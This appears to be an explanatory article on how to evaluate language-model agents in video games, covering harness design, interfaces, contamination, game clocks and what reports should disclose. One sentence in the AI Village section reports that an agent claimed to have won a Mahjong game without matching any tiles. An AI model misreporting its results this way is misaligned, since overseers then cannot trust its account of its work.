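# Evaluating language-model agents in open-ended video games

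## What it means to test a language model with a video game

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further to follow instructions and to work through problems in writing before it answers. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so it can work from a screenshot. Neither kind can play a game on its own, because a model takes an input, returns an output and stops. To test a model on a game, researchers run it in a loop, and a language model run this way is called a language-model agent. The agent receives an observation of the game, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, often thousands of times.

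The harness is the software that keeps the loop going. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* likewise defines the agent as the decision-making loop that the model drives, and the harness as the scaffold that provides context, tools and execution. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the interface through which developers reach its Claude models keeps no record of earlier turns, so the harness must resend the past actions, the instructions and the list of available tools each turn. Any score in a game therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

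Researchers choose games for several reasons. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmartPlay* that games have measurable outcomes and require planning, spatial reasoning and judgment of odds. Some games also generate a new world for each run, which makes memorized answers less useful. In Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon, explains that he wanted to see how the model handles very long tasks.

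### One turn of play

In Pokémon, the player walks a character through towns and countryside, catches and trains creatures, and earns badges by beating the leaders of "gyms". In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played Pokémon FireRed through a small harness of about 800 lines of code. The blogger qingze published the harness in full in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

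The harness waits for the picture on an emulated Game Boy to stop changing, takes a screenshot, doubles its size and sends it to the model, along with the model's own notes and a fixed question about what to do next. The model briefly describes what is on the screen and what it intends to do. It then calls a tool, which is a command that the harness offers and carries out. This tool accepts a short sequence of button presses, such as "up" five times to walk along a corridor. The emulator executes the presses, and the next screenshot shows whether the character moved or bumped into something.

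Thousands of screenshots would exceed the amount of input a model can take, so every twenty turns the harness has the model write a summary, which replaces the old pictures and text. The harness keeps the model's notes unchanged. Early in the run, the character walked into a ledge. The model searched along it, found a gap, and noted that characters can cross ledges only downward. According to qingze, the model had no further trouble with ledges.

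The loop can work without pictures or buttons. In 2023 most language models could not take images, so Wu and colleagues converted scenes into written descriptions. They prompted the model to reason about its next action, then had it pick one from a fixed list. The list had 17 entries for Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, and four for Minecraft itself, where a hand-coded program handled navigation. This made the model's job much easier than it sounds. In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the games researcher Julian Togelius says that a language model's first difficulty is understanding what it is looking at, and a written description removes most of that difficulty.

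### Rhythm games and sandbox worlds

An open-ended game lets players choose their goals or routes, and there are many ways to do well. A linear game gives every player the same challenges in the same order. Most games fall in between. Pokémon, for example, has a story with an ending, but the player picks the team and can vary the order of many tasks.

Sandbox worlds such as Minecraft are near the open end of the range. Players gather materials, build, fight and explore as they like, but the freedom to experiment with how the world works matters more than the freedom to roam a large map. Crafter is a small-scale example. It has 22 achievements, the deepest of which are seven steps down a chain of prerequisites. The player chooses which to try next and has to keep up health, food, water and rest while pursuing them. The manual that Wu and colleagues supplied left out some quantities, such as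 how many stones a furnace takes, so the agent had to find these out by trial and error.

A rhythm game is nearly the opposite, because the player knows exactly what to do and the difficulty is doing it on time. *Rhythmic Fitness Beat 'Em All using Real-Time Monocular Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a typical design, in a game that people play by moving in front of a phone camera. An icon shows the expected move, and a ring closes on the icon, reaching it on the beat. To measure how far the player was from the beat, the game uses the time when the camera captured the completed move. The software recognizes the move later, so using that time would make players who hit the beat register as late. The game also corrects for delays in the sound and the television.

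Language models have difficulty responding within fractions of a second. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, or about 38 beats of a song at 120 beats a minute. An agent this slow cannot respond to each cue as it appears, so it can play only if the game pauses for it, if it plans its button presses well ahead, or if a faster program handles the timing.

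Rhythm games and sandbox games are useful together because they test different abilities. A rhythm game is hardly open-ended, but because its goal is fixed, a poor result points to timing or perception rather than a bad choice of goal. In a sandbox game, a delay of a few seconds usually matters little, though it matters more in a fight, and an agent that loses track of its plan does badly. An evaluator who used only one kind could easily mistake a slow agent for an incompetent one, or a quick agent for one that can plan.

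### Capability and adaptation

Capability is what an agent can do under stated conditions, whatever the source of the skill. Adaptation is how well the agent copes with rules or situations it has not encountered before, and how much it improves as it gains experience with them. Reports that an agent has finished a game often conflate the two.

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids, but did not publish the number of steps or attempts. In qingze's partial replication, the model won the first of the eight badges in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This demonstrates capability, but the logs also show that much of the skill came from remembered knowledge of the game. At turn 78 the model wrote in its notes that it would have to collect an item called Oak's Parcel and deliver it to a professor. Nothing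 on the screen had mentioned the parcel, and the model did not receive it until turn 219. The instructions had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon games, but this made little difference.

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data include a game's walkthroughs, code or solutions. People have written about Pokémon FireRed for two decades, so a model trained on internet text has probably been trained on many guides to the game.

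As a check, qingze ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, a game the model seemed to remember less about. It spent 763 turns, with three fresh starts, and never got across one early stretch of road, although it had correctly worked out how the ledges there behave. This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one run of each game and the road in Crystal may be harder to cross than its counterpart in FireRed. The parcel is better evidence of memory, because the model could not have read the item's name on a screen that had not shown it.

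An agent can also be tested in a game that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation built a set of these for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, and in some games it can also select a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. According to *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games, the agent has to act, watch what changes, and infer what the objects are for, how the world responds and what might count as winning. It then has to apply those conclusions in later levels, which add new elements. In the foundation's tests, human players solved every game. An agent that also solves them has shown that it can adapt, even though the games are much smaller than FireRed.

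The foundation goes further and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which it measures by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. An evaluator can use the distinction without accepting that definition. A single game can involve both sides of the distinction. FireRed is very familiar, but the note about ledges was a small piece of adaptation within it. Unfamiliar games can also become familiar through training. The foundation reports that when Google's Gemini 3 worked on one of the foundation's earlier puzzle sets, it used the correct number code for colours although the prompt never gave it. This strongly suggests that such puzzles were in the training data.

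### From specialist programs to finished games

Programs that play games are much older than language models. In the 1950s, researchers were working on programs for chess and checkers, which have explicit rules and boards that can be described compactly. In 2015 a program learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward such as the score. AlphaGo used reinforcement learning to play Go in 2016, and in 2019 AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used it to play StarCraft II and Dota 2, which run in real time. These programs were specialists, and Luo and colleagues stress that playing one game well is a separate achievement from transferring to another. Experiments with Atari in 2018 showed that a trained program could fail when researchers only switched the same game to a different mode.

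Language models came to games with broad knowledge but no practice at the specific game. In 2023, Voyager used a language model to write short programs that controlled a Minecraft character, and kept the useful ones in a library. SmartPlay, released the same year, tested language models on six games. The GPT-4 models came close to the human baseline on the simplest games but reached only about a third of that baseline, or less, on Crafter. Later collections include BALROG (2024), VideoGameBench (2025) and *Orak* (2025), which covers 12 commercial games.

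Pokémon brought this kind of testing to a wider audience in 2025. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay on the picture to make sense of the game world and did not finish the game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that year on a stream run by an engineer from outside Google, with some help from the developer. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* describes that intervention as light.

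Models then completed several games in quick succession. Claude Opus 4.7 had beaten Pokémon Red by May 2026, and Fable 5 finished FireRed in June. In September, GPT-6 Astra used an enthusiast's set-up to complete Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 3,336 tool calls (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*). In October, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) described four agents that defeated the game's final boss.

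The progress is real, but the runs can't be placed on a single scale because each had its own harness and rules. For example, Portal was paused while Astra was thinking, and the enthusiast who ran it warned against treating the result as a benchmark.

### The choices an evaluator makes

To get a result that others can interpret, evaluators have to decide a few things, preferably before the first run and in roughly this order.

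The test starts with an interface, which defines what the agent can observe and do. Luo and colleagues contrast Cradle, a system that works through screenshots, keyboard and mouse, with Orak, which uses a structured software interface. Both make it easier to compare models, but success with one is not evidence of the same skill as success with the other.

The evaluator must also choose what happens to game time while the model thinks. It can keep running (a live clock), stop (a paused clock), or advance by a fixed amount for each token the model generates (a token clock). This choice alone can decide the result. In Orak, every model tested scored zero when StarCraft ran in real time at its original, hard setting.

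It makes sense to choose the game only after settling the interface and the clock, because they determine which skills the game will test. For instance, a rhythm game that pauses while the model chooses an action does little to test reaction speed. The evaluator should also check how much has been published about the game, since the model may have been trained on that material.

Scoring requires the same care. Many runs never reach an ending, so evaluators often count intermediate milestones, such as making an iron tool. Others count steps, which can mislead. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* observes that Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one turn than earlier models had. This partly explains its lower step count, and a count of button presses might have shown less improvement.

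A test of adaptation requires a baseline. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses games whose rules the player has to discover, and compares progress when the rules are given and when they are not. This helps separate trouble finding the rules from trouble applying them. Other designs change the rules of a known game, or measure whether the agent improves when it plays again.

The last step is inference, from the score to a claim about what the agent can do elsewhere. The earlier choices limit how broad that claim can be. Because their agents already knew a great deal about Minecraft, Faldor and colleagues present the run as a test of turning such knowledge into working programs and teamwork for more than a day, not of playing an unknown game.

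## Connecting the model to the game

Designers choose separately what the model receives and what it can do in reply. For example, a model can receive screenshots and answer with high-level commands, or read a text description and press one button at a time. In practice, most set-ups resemble one of four types.

### Types of interface

The simplest interface gives the model screenshots and control of a keyboard and mouse. The model has to recognize what is on the screen, locate it precisely enough to click on it, and decide what to do. The main advantage of this setup is that it works for almost any game, but a model with weak vision will do badly at everything, however well it plans.

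A text description like SmartPlay's avoids this problem but may include things a human player could not see at that moment. According to *Orak*, a careful viewer could derive the whole text from a screenshot in five of its 12 games, while in six others the text includes extra information, such as off-screen items.

High-level commands simplify how the model acts in the game. In *Orak*'s version of the fighting game Street Fighter III, the model chooses from 15 to 20 actions such as "move closer" or "low punch". In its version of Super Mario, Mario runs to the right automatically, and the model only decides how high he should jump. A good score there is evidence that the model can judge obstacles, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could steer Mario.

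When a programming library connects the model to the game, the model writes code that plays. *Orak*'s Minecraft agent writes JavaScript for Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft character. One program can carry out a long series of actions without another call to the model, so the test largely measures programming skill and knowledge of the game.

*Orak* tests how much the choice of input matters by giving the same models text, images or both, and scores each game as a percentage of the maximum. In Stardew Valley, a farming game where the task was to earn money from crops over 13 in-game days, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.4 from text and zero from images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 53.6 to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 59.2 to 7.6. An evaluator who tried only screenshots might have wrongly concluded that these models could not plan a farm.

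Adding images to the text had mixed effects. Claude's score in Street Fighter doubled from 16.7 to 33.3, but GPT-4o's score in the courtroom game Ace Attorney fell from 85.3 to 53.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and vision has improved since, as the screenshot-only FireRed run shows. It is still worth trying more than one kind of input before attributing a low score to poor planning.

### What the harness adds

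Most harnesses do more than pass messages between the model and the game. Their additions fall roughly into perception, memory, reasoning and tools.

A perception module turns the picture into something easier to use, such as a table of coordinates. A memory module keeps recent states and actions, and sometimes lessons from the model's mistakes. A reasoning module makes the model work through the situation before it acts, perhaps by criticizing its last move or splitting the goal into subtasks. The tools may include a pathfinder, which returns a route to a given destination.

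*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also has functions that are easier to overlook. It checks the model's output and controls whether to retry after an error and when to stop. A model that often produces badly formatted commands will look much better in a harness that lets it retry than in one that counts each bad command as a lost turn.

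### Switching the parts on and off

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness with modules that an evaluator can turn on or off. The 2025 version reports results for 13 models on six games. Three of the models could not take images, so they played only with the harness and could not play Super Mario Bros. at all.

The games were Super Mario Bros., Ace Attorney, and four grid games: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; Tetris; 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together; and Candy Crush, where the player lines up matching candies. For the grid games, the perception module took the layout from the game's data and gave the model a table with entries such as "Box at (2,3)".

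The researchers also measured random play as a baseline. Without the harness, 60% of runs beat it, compared with 86.7% with the harness. The table gives the scores of four models without and then with the harness. Each game has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Super Mario Bros. | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
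| Random play | 0 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 116.5 | 987 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 59.0 → 147.3 | 1,028 → 2,047 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 126.3 → 484.0 | 1,430 → 1,419 | 3 → 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 120.5 → 117.3 | 177.3 → 416.3 | 1,025 → 1,498 | 8 → 7 |
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 31.0 → 42.0 | 128.2 → 128.0 | 106.0 → 647.0 | 1,955 → 3,445 | 8 → 16 |

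Most entries are averages of three runs, but all the Ace Attorney scores and the entries for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, come from single runs.

The harness helped most in Candy Crush, where o3 scored slightly below random play without it and more than five times as high as random play with it. It barely helped the stronger models in 2048. Across all the models, the improvement was statistically significant in every game except Super Mario Bros., where scores varied widely from run to run. Beating random play can also be a small achievement, as in 2048, where GPT-4o with the harness did so by about six points.

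To find out which module was responsible, the researchers tested six models on Sokoban and 2048 with each module separately. In Sokoban, perception accounted for most of the improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.3 with no help, 1.3 with memory alone, and 5.3 with perception, with or without memory. In 2048, memory helped the weaker models more than perception did. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from 70.4 to 107.0 with memory, but only to 73.3 with perception. Three of the six models scored zero in Sokoban whichever modules they had, so a harness can't supply an ability that a model lacks entirely.

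Two details complicate the results. First, the perception module for grid games replaces vision instead of improving it, and xAI's Grok-3 mini, which took no images, came second in Sokoban. Second, o3 wrote the reflections for the memory module and described the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. GPT-4o's score with the harness therefore partly reflects o3's abilities. An evaluator who wants to rank models would do better to have each model write its own reflections, or at least to report scores with both its own and o3's.

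*Orak* tested reasoning modules across all 12 games, but with only two models. It compared asking the model directly for an action with adding reflection on past actions, planning, or both. GPT-4o did best overall with both, at an average rank of 2.2 (lower is better), against 3.0 or worse for the alternatives. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from Meta, did best with reflection alone. *Orak* suggests that longer prompts may confuse small models. That is plausible, but Llama scored zero in five games under every arrangement, so its comparison rests on the other seven.

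Even for GPT-4o, results varied widely around the average, and no module helped reliably. Reflection alone raised its Ace Attorney score from 49.9 to 85.3, but adding planning lowered it to 52.8. In Stardew Valley, reflection alone cut the score from 34.5 to 15.6, while reflection and planning together raised it to 81.4.

This matters for *Orak*'s main ranking of 15 models, because *Orak* gave every model the arrangement that had worked best for GPT-4o in each game. Holding the harness constant is good practice, but this choice of harness may have helped GPT-4o tie with the newer GPT-5 in average rank.

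### The Pokémon runs of 2025

The best-known unfair comparison is between Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon. In early 2025, Anthropic used Pokémon Red to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That spring, Google employees publicly pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone much further in Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. According to the blog post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude did in about 215,000.

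Claude and Gemini had very different harnesses. Claude received a screenshot overlaid with a coordinate grid, and could use a tool to walk the character to any reachable square on the screen. Gemini's screenshots had more detailed text labels, and it also received a map written out as text. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says the harness took some of this information from the game's memory. Every 25 turns, a separately prompted copy of Gemini tried to point out the player's mistakes. Other copies handled pathfinding and the boulder puzzles in one late dungeon.

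Joel Z, who developed the Gemini stream, also changed the harness during the run. On April 14 he added the pathfinder, which Gemini used to solve a maze in the villains' hideout. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been more successful than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

People who had watched both streams closely disagreed about which model had more help with navigation. The post's author thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool. A commenter objected that Claude's tool could only reach places already on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map it had explored, so Gemini didn't have to work out how to get around walls. If informed viewers can't tell which model has the advantage, nobody can correct the scores for it.

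The obvious remedy is to run the models in one harness. The blog *Research Notes* did this with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and added a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map. The tool helped immediately, but only a little. For instance, the model no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center. The early impression from these experiments was that the models differed only subtly. Without a refined harness, models from all three companies struggled to get out of the bedroom where the game begins.

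The model still matters. When Google's researchers compared different Gemini models in the same Pokémon harness, the choice of model strongly affected progress. Because the harness was the same, that comparison supports a claim about the models, unlike a comparison of Gemini with Claude.

Later in 2025, GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, with another harness and another way of counting steps. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such runs made it impossible to tell whether success came from the model, the agent's design or built-in assumptions that made the screen easier to read. In its benchmark, every agent plays Pokémon Emerald and receives the picture plus limited data about its team, such as health and levels. The agent has to find items and moving obstacles from the picture. To keep costs down, the first version stops at the first gym.

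They report that no frontier model made more than trivial progress there without a sophisticated harness. That no longer holds for Pokémon in general, since Fable 5 won its first FireRed badge in qingze's small harness a few months later. The case for a common set-up still applies.

### A week with general tools

Unlike the Pokémon harnesses, a test that the AI Village ran in 2025, when GPT-5 was new, gave agents no game-specific tools. The AI Village is a public project in which several agents share a group chat and each has its own computer. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that seven agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as they could. They chose the games themselves and did not win any.

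Many of the failures had little to do with strategy. GPT-5 played Minesweeper all week without reading the board accurately, and spent the equivalent of a day and a half on a scoresheet that it struggled to share. Grok 4 had trouble writing its mouse and keyboard commands in the required format. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them because it mistook its own misclicks for bugs. o3 treated old tasks in its notes as current and searched for a spreadsheet that probably did not exist.

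Claude Opus 4.1 reported winning a game of Mahjong Solitaire in which it had not matched any tiles. An evaluator who relied on the agents' reports would have recorded a win. Claude Opus 4 was more successful. It solved one of the six word puzzles in a daily challenge and reached the 256 tile in 2048, three doublings short of the goal.

Two of these models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also finished Pokémon games that year in purpose-built harnesses. The games, the time allowed and the instructions all differed, so the contrast isn't a clean experiment, but it does show that two accurate descriptions of the same model can differ widely. The week's results are also from 2025 and are out of date as a description of current agents. GPT-6 Astra has since finished Portal, at an API price of under $600 according to Notebookcheck.

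### When the model writes the player

The interface can change what a model has to do in Tetris. In *lmgame-Bench*, the model chooses moves during play, so each decision tests whether it can picture how a piece will fit. Most models scored close to random play without the harness. The best score with the harness was o3's 42, about four times that of random play.

Suppose instead that the model writes a program before the game begins. The program rates each possible landing place by the gaps it would leave and the height of the stack, then picks the best one. The model never has to look at a board, but it needs to know what makes a good Tetris position and how to turn that into code. Once the code works, the program can place thousands of pieces by the same rule. A model could therefore do very well on one of these tests and badly on the other, even though both could fairly be called "Tetris".

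The same applies to NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text symbols, where a single level can take hundreds of keypresses. An agent that chooses every keypress has to stay attentive through long stretches of walking. With a code tool, it could write a routine that explores until a monster appears or the character's health drops. This saves many model calls, but the agent has to foresee every reason to stop. If the routine doesn't check for hunger, for example, the character could starve.

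Code can also check an agent's moves without choosing them. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that checked proposed moves, and the researchers used it to filter the same model's choices. With the filter, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. In 16 single-player games, Flash's average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, a moderate gain that put it ahead of Pro's 0.707.

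GPT-6 Astra played World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, without ever receiving a picture of the game. New characters begin in a starting zone and carry out quests, such as killing a number of boars. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that the model, playing on a private server, cleared the orc starting zone in 40 minutes without dying.

A fuller account in Chinese, 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, explains how. The open-source framework, agent-wow, left fighting, navigation and quests to the model. From a single prompt, Astra built what it needed:

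- It subscribed to 28 types of message from the game server, covering such things as creature movements and combat, and wrote a Python script that turned them into a constantly updated model of the world.
- It read the server's database files to learn what each quest required, which quests had to come first and where the enemies appeared.
- It wrote a pathfinding program that loaded the server's navigation map and returned a walkable route between two points.

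Astra then worked through the quests in order. It sold unwanted items, switched to better weapons and learned new skills before entering the last cave, where it completed two quests in one trip. In a few places the navigation map marked a route as passable where there should have been a wall, and the character walked through.

This is an impressive demonstration of software engineering, because Astra had to interpret a stream of technical messages and write several programs that worked together. But it does not test most of what a new World of Warcraft player finds difficult, such as noticing things on the screen, finding the way and discovering where the quest targets are. The developer compared reading the database to a person spending hours with an online guide, but such guides do not normally include the server's exact coordinates and navigation files.

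克雷西 credits Astra with working out its preparations from the quest data, because the prompt did not mention them. Players have been writing about the game since 2004, so contamination could also explain the preparations, and the run can't show which explanation is right. An evaluator also has to decide before the run whether exploiting a fault in the map, as with the walls, counts as legitimate play.

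### Bare or rich?

Some evaluators favor bare interfaces because they want to know what the model itself contributes. *claude plays pokemon opus 4 5 follow up* argues that the Claude stream is a better test of underlying progress than similar Pokémon projects, which give their models much more help. If an interface includes enough pathfinders and puzzle-solvers, the evaluation mostly measures the work of the people who wrote those tools.

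The case for rich interfaces is that people rarely use models without tools. A deployed agent has files, notes, search and the ability to run code, and the company that deploys it cares how well the whole system works. A bare interface may also measure only the model's weakest ability. In 2025 that was often vision, so a test based on screenshots was a poor measure of planning.

A 2026 result shows that the harness can greatly change the scores of even the strongest models. The blogger Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described earlier, with the default harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. It also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. As described, these features concern memory and contain no hints about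 the games. The default harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so it would be strange to call 62.7% the model's "true" score.

Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. Most of their evidence comes from programming benchmarks. On one, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in a standard harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points.

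To separate the influences, they treat a score B as depending on a model M and a harness H, and split its variance into three parts:

Var B(M, H) = Var_M(E_H B) + Var_H(E_M B) + interaction

The model term measures how much models differ after averaging each model's scores over the harnesses. The harness term measures how much harnesses differ after averaging each harness's scores over the models. The interaction term is large when a harness helps some models much more than others.

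In the *lmgame-Bench* scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the harness matters more than the model depends on the game. In Candy Crush, the two models' averages over both settings differ by only about 8 points, while the averages with and without the harness differ by about 298. The harness accounts for roughly 96% of the variance. Gemini scored higher than Claude without the harness and lower with it, although three runs per setting are too few to be confident of the reversal. In 2048, the model matters more, with a difference of about 5 points between models and about 2 between harness settings.

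Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clear ranking for that harness only, or run every model in several harnesses and report how the ranking changes. For games, a sensible minimum is one bare and one rich harness. This doubles the number of runs, which is a real objection when a single playthrough takes weeks, but a short section of the game is often enough.

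Some kinds of assistance can reasonably count as part of the agent, such as memory that would work equally well for an unrelated task like filing invoices. A component built only for boulder puzzles solves one part of one game, so its success should not count toward general ability. A pathfinder that the model writes for itself, as Astra did, is the model's own work, but the data files the pathfinder uses are outside help.

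### What a report must disclose

A reader should be able to rebuild the set-up from the report. Publishing the code and the full logs is the easiest way to achieve this. Otherwise the report needs to state at least the following:

- The exact model version and its reasoning setting, along with any other model that works inside the harness as a critic, screen reader or note-taker.
- Everything the model receives each turn, including data from the game's memory or server, and which of it a human player could not see.
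- The actions available, how many the model can queue in one turn, and what each high-level command does on its own.
- Every tool, who wrote it, and which files, guides or websites it can reach.
- What the harness remembers, when it shortens the history, and whether the model's reasoning carries over between calls.
- The full prompts, including hints about the game, and which model the evaluator used when tuning them.
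- How the harness handles invalid commands, crashes and exploits, and when it ends a run.
- Whether game time runs while the model is thinking.
- Any change to the harness or human intervention during a run, with the point at which it happened.
- The number of runs, including abandoned ones, the cost, and the definition of a "step" or "action".
- The score of random play and, if the report compares models, the scores of all of them in the same harness.

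## Deciding whether the game waits while the model thinks

Latency is the time between an observation and the action the model chooses in response. Many games redraw the screen 60 times a second, so an agent that takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a screenshot acts 90 frames late. By then, an approaching enemy may already have hit the character. At one action per response, a 1.5-second latency also limits the agent to 40 actions a minute. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 6.1 seconds per call for GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort, which allows about ten actions a minute.

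The game may add a further delay before it applies the model's action. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures action age, the time from the observation until the game applies the action. In one of the paper's games of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds and the model took 824 milliseconds to choose "left". Left was safe when the model received the board, but the snake moved down before the turn took effect, so the turn led it into a deadly obstacle.

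### Four clocks

An evaluator can control the effect of latency by choosing a clock. Besides the live, paused and token clocks, an evaluator can use a slowed clock, which runs at a fraction of normal speed while the model thinks. With a 16-fold slowdown, an eight-second response takes half a second of game time. The token clock counts every token the model generates, including hidden reasoning.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, define the delay under a token clock as

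Δt = n / κ

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts and κ is the number of tokens per game second. If a model generates 500 tokens and the rate is 100 tokens per game second, the action takes effect 500 / 100 = 5 game seconds after the observation. It makes no difference whether the server really took two seconds or twenty. The model also misses any screenshots from those five seconds and next receives the most recent one.

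| Clock | What the score measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Live | How the whole system performs, including the servers and the network | Whether a failure came from slowness or from a bad choice |
| Slowed | How much extra time the agent needs | Performance at normal speed |
| Paused | The quality of the choices when thinking costs no game time | Reaction speed and the cost of thinking too long |
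| Token | Whether the model chooses well without reasoning for too long | Server speed and the time taken to process the input |

The token clock makes results easier to reproduce because server load does not affect them. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, compared it with real time on DeepSeek's servers and found that token counts predicted running time almost perfectly (R² = 0.9986). But they warn against using it to compare different model families, partly because models divide text into tokens differently.

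Even when the game pauses while the model thinks, the details of the pause are worth reporting. In Realtime-Bench, the game advances by one second after each action, so an enemy can change direction between screenshots.

Whether the game pauses while the model thinks can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a decision model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. Both received text descriptions of six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Sol did better in five of the six when the games were paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 to Jev's 13.51, because Sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. Evaluators who want to know why an agent fails should therefore run the same tasks both live and paused.

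### Realtime-Bench: 50 tasks under three clocks

Realtime-Bench (not the RealtimeBench of Pan and colleagues) has 30 web tasks and 20 games. In one web task the agent must win a live auction, and in one game it must steer a snake to five apples. The model receives one screenshot per game second, along with labels for clickable items, which make aiming easier.

Tang and colleagues ran 12 models on the live clock, three times each. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 42% to 44% of tasks per run at high reasoning effort. It completed 36% of the tasks all three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with about 27% at low effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 16% to 17%. Speed alone did not help much. OpenAI Decisions, another decision model, took only 1.1 seconds per decision but succeeded in about 9% of attempts.

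They then ran six of the models under all three clocks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed at low reasoning effort. The live figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | Live | 32 tokens per game second | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
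| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3 | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5 completed four times as many tasks on the paused clock as on the live clock. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which their developers built for fast conversation, nearly kept up with the other models on the live clock but fell far behind on the paused clock, where their speed no longer made up for weaker play. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only six points lower at 64 tokens per game second than on the paused clock, but 33 points lower on the live clock. This suggests that most of its live losses came from delays that the token clock does not count, such as waiting for the server.

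More reasoning helped all six models when the game was paused. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rose from 42% at low effort to 58% at high effort. When the game ran live, its average fell from 18% to about 11% with the same change in effort. At 64 tokens per game second, the effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30%, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%. No single reasoning setting is best for a live game, so an evaluator should try at least two.

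To find out why agents failed, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra read the records of the live runs and assign each failure one main cause. It labeled 2,326 failures:

- In 19%, the model reasoned for too long. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost a board game with a 10-second limit per move because it spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates before its first move.
- In 13%, the model acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted. In a driving game, Astra itself noted a gap in the road and clear pavement to the right, then waited a second and crashed.
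- In 9%, the model missed a change in the situation.
- In about 16%, it made a mistake with the controls, such as clicking in the wrong place.
- In about 21%, the attempt ended unfinished with no more specific cause.

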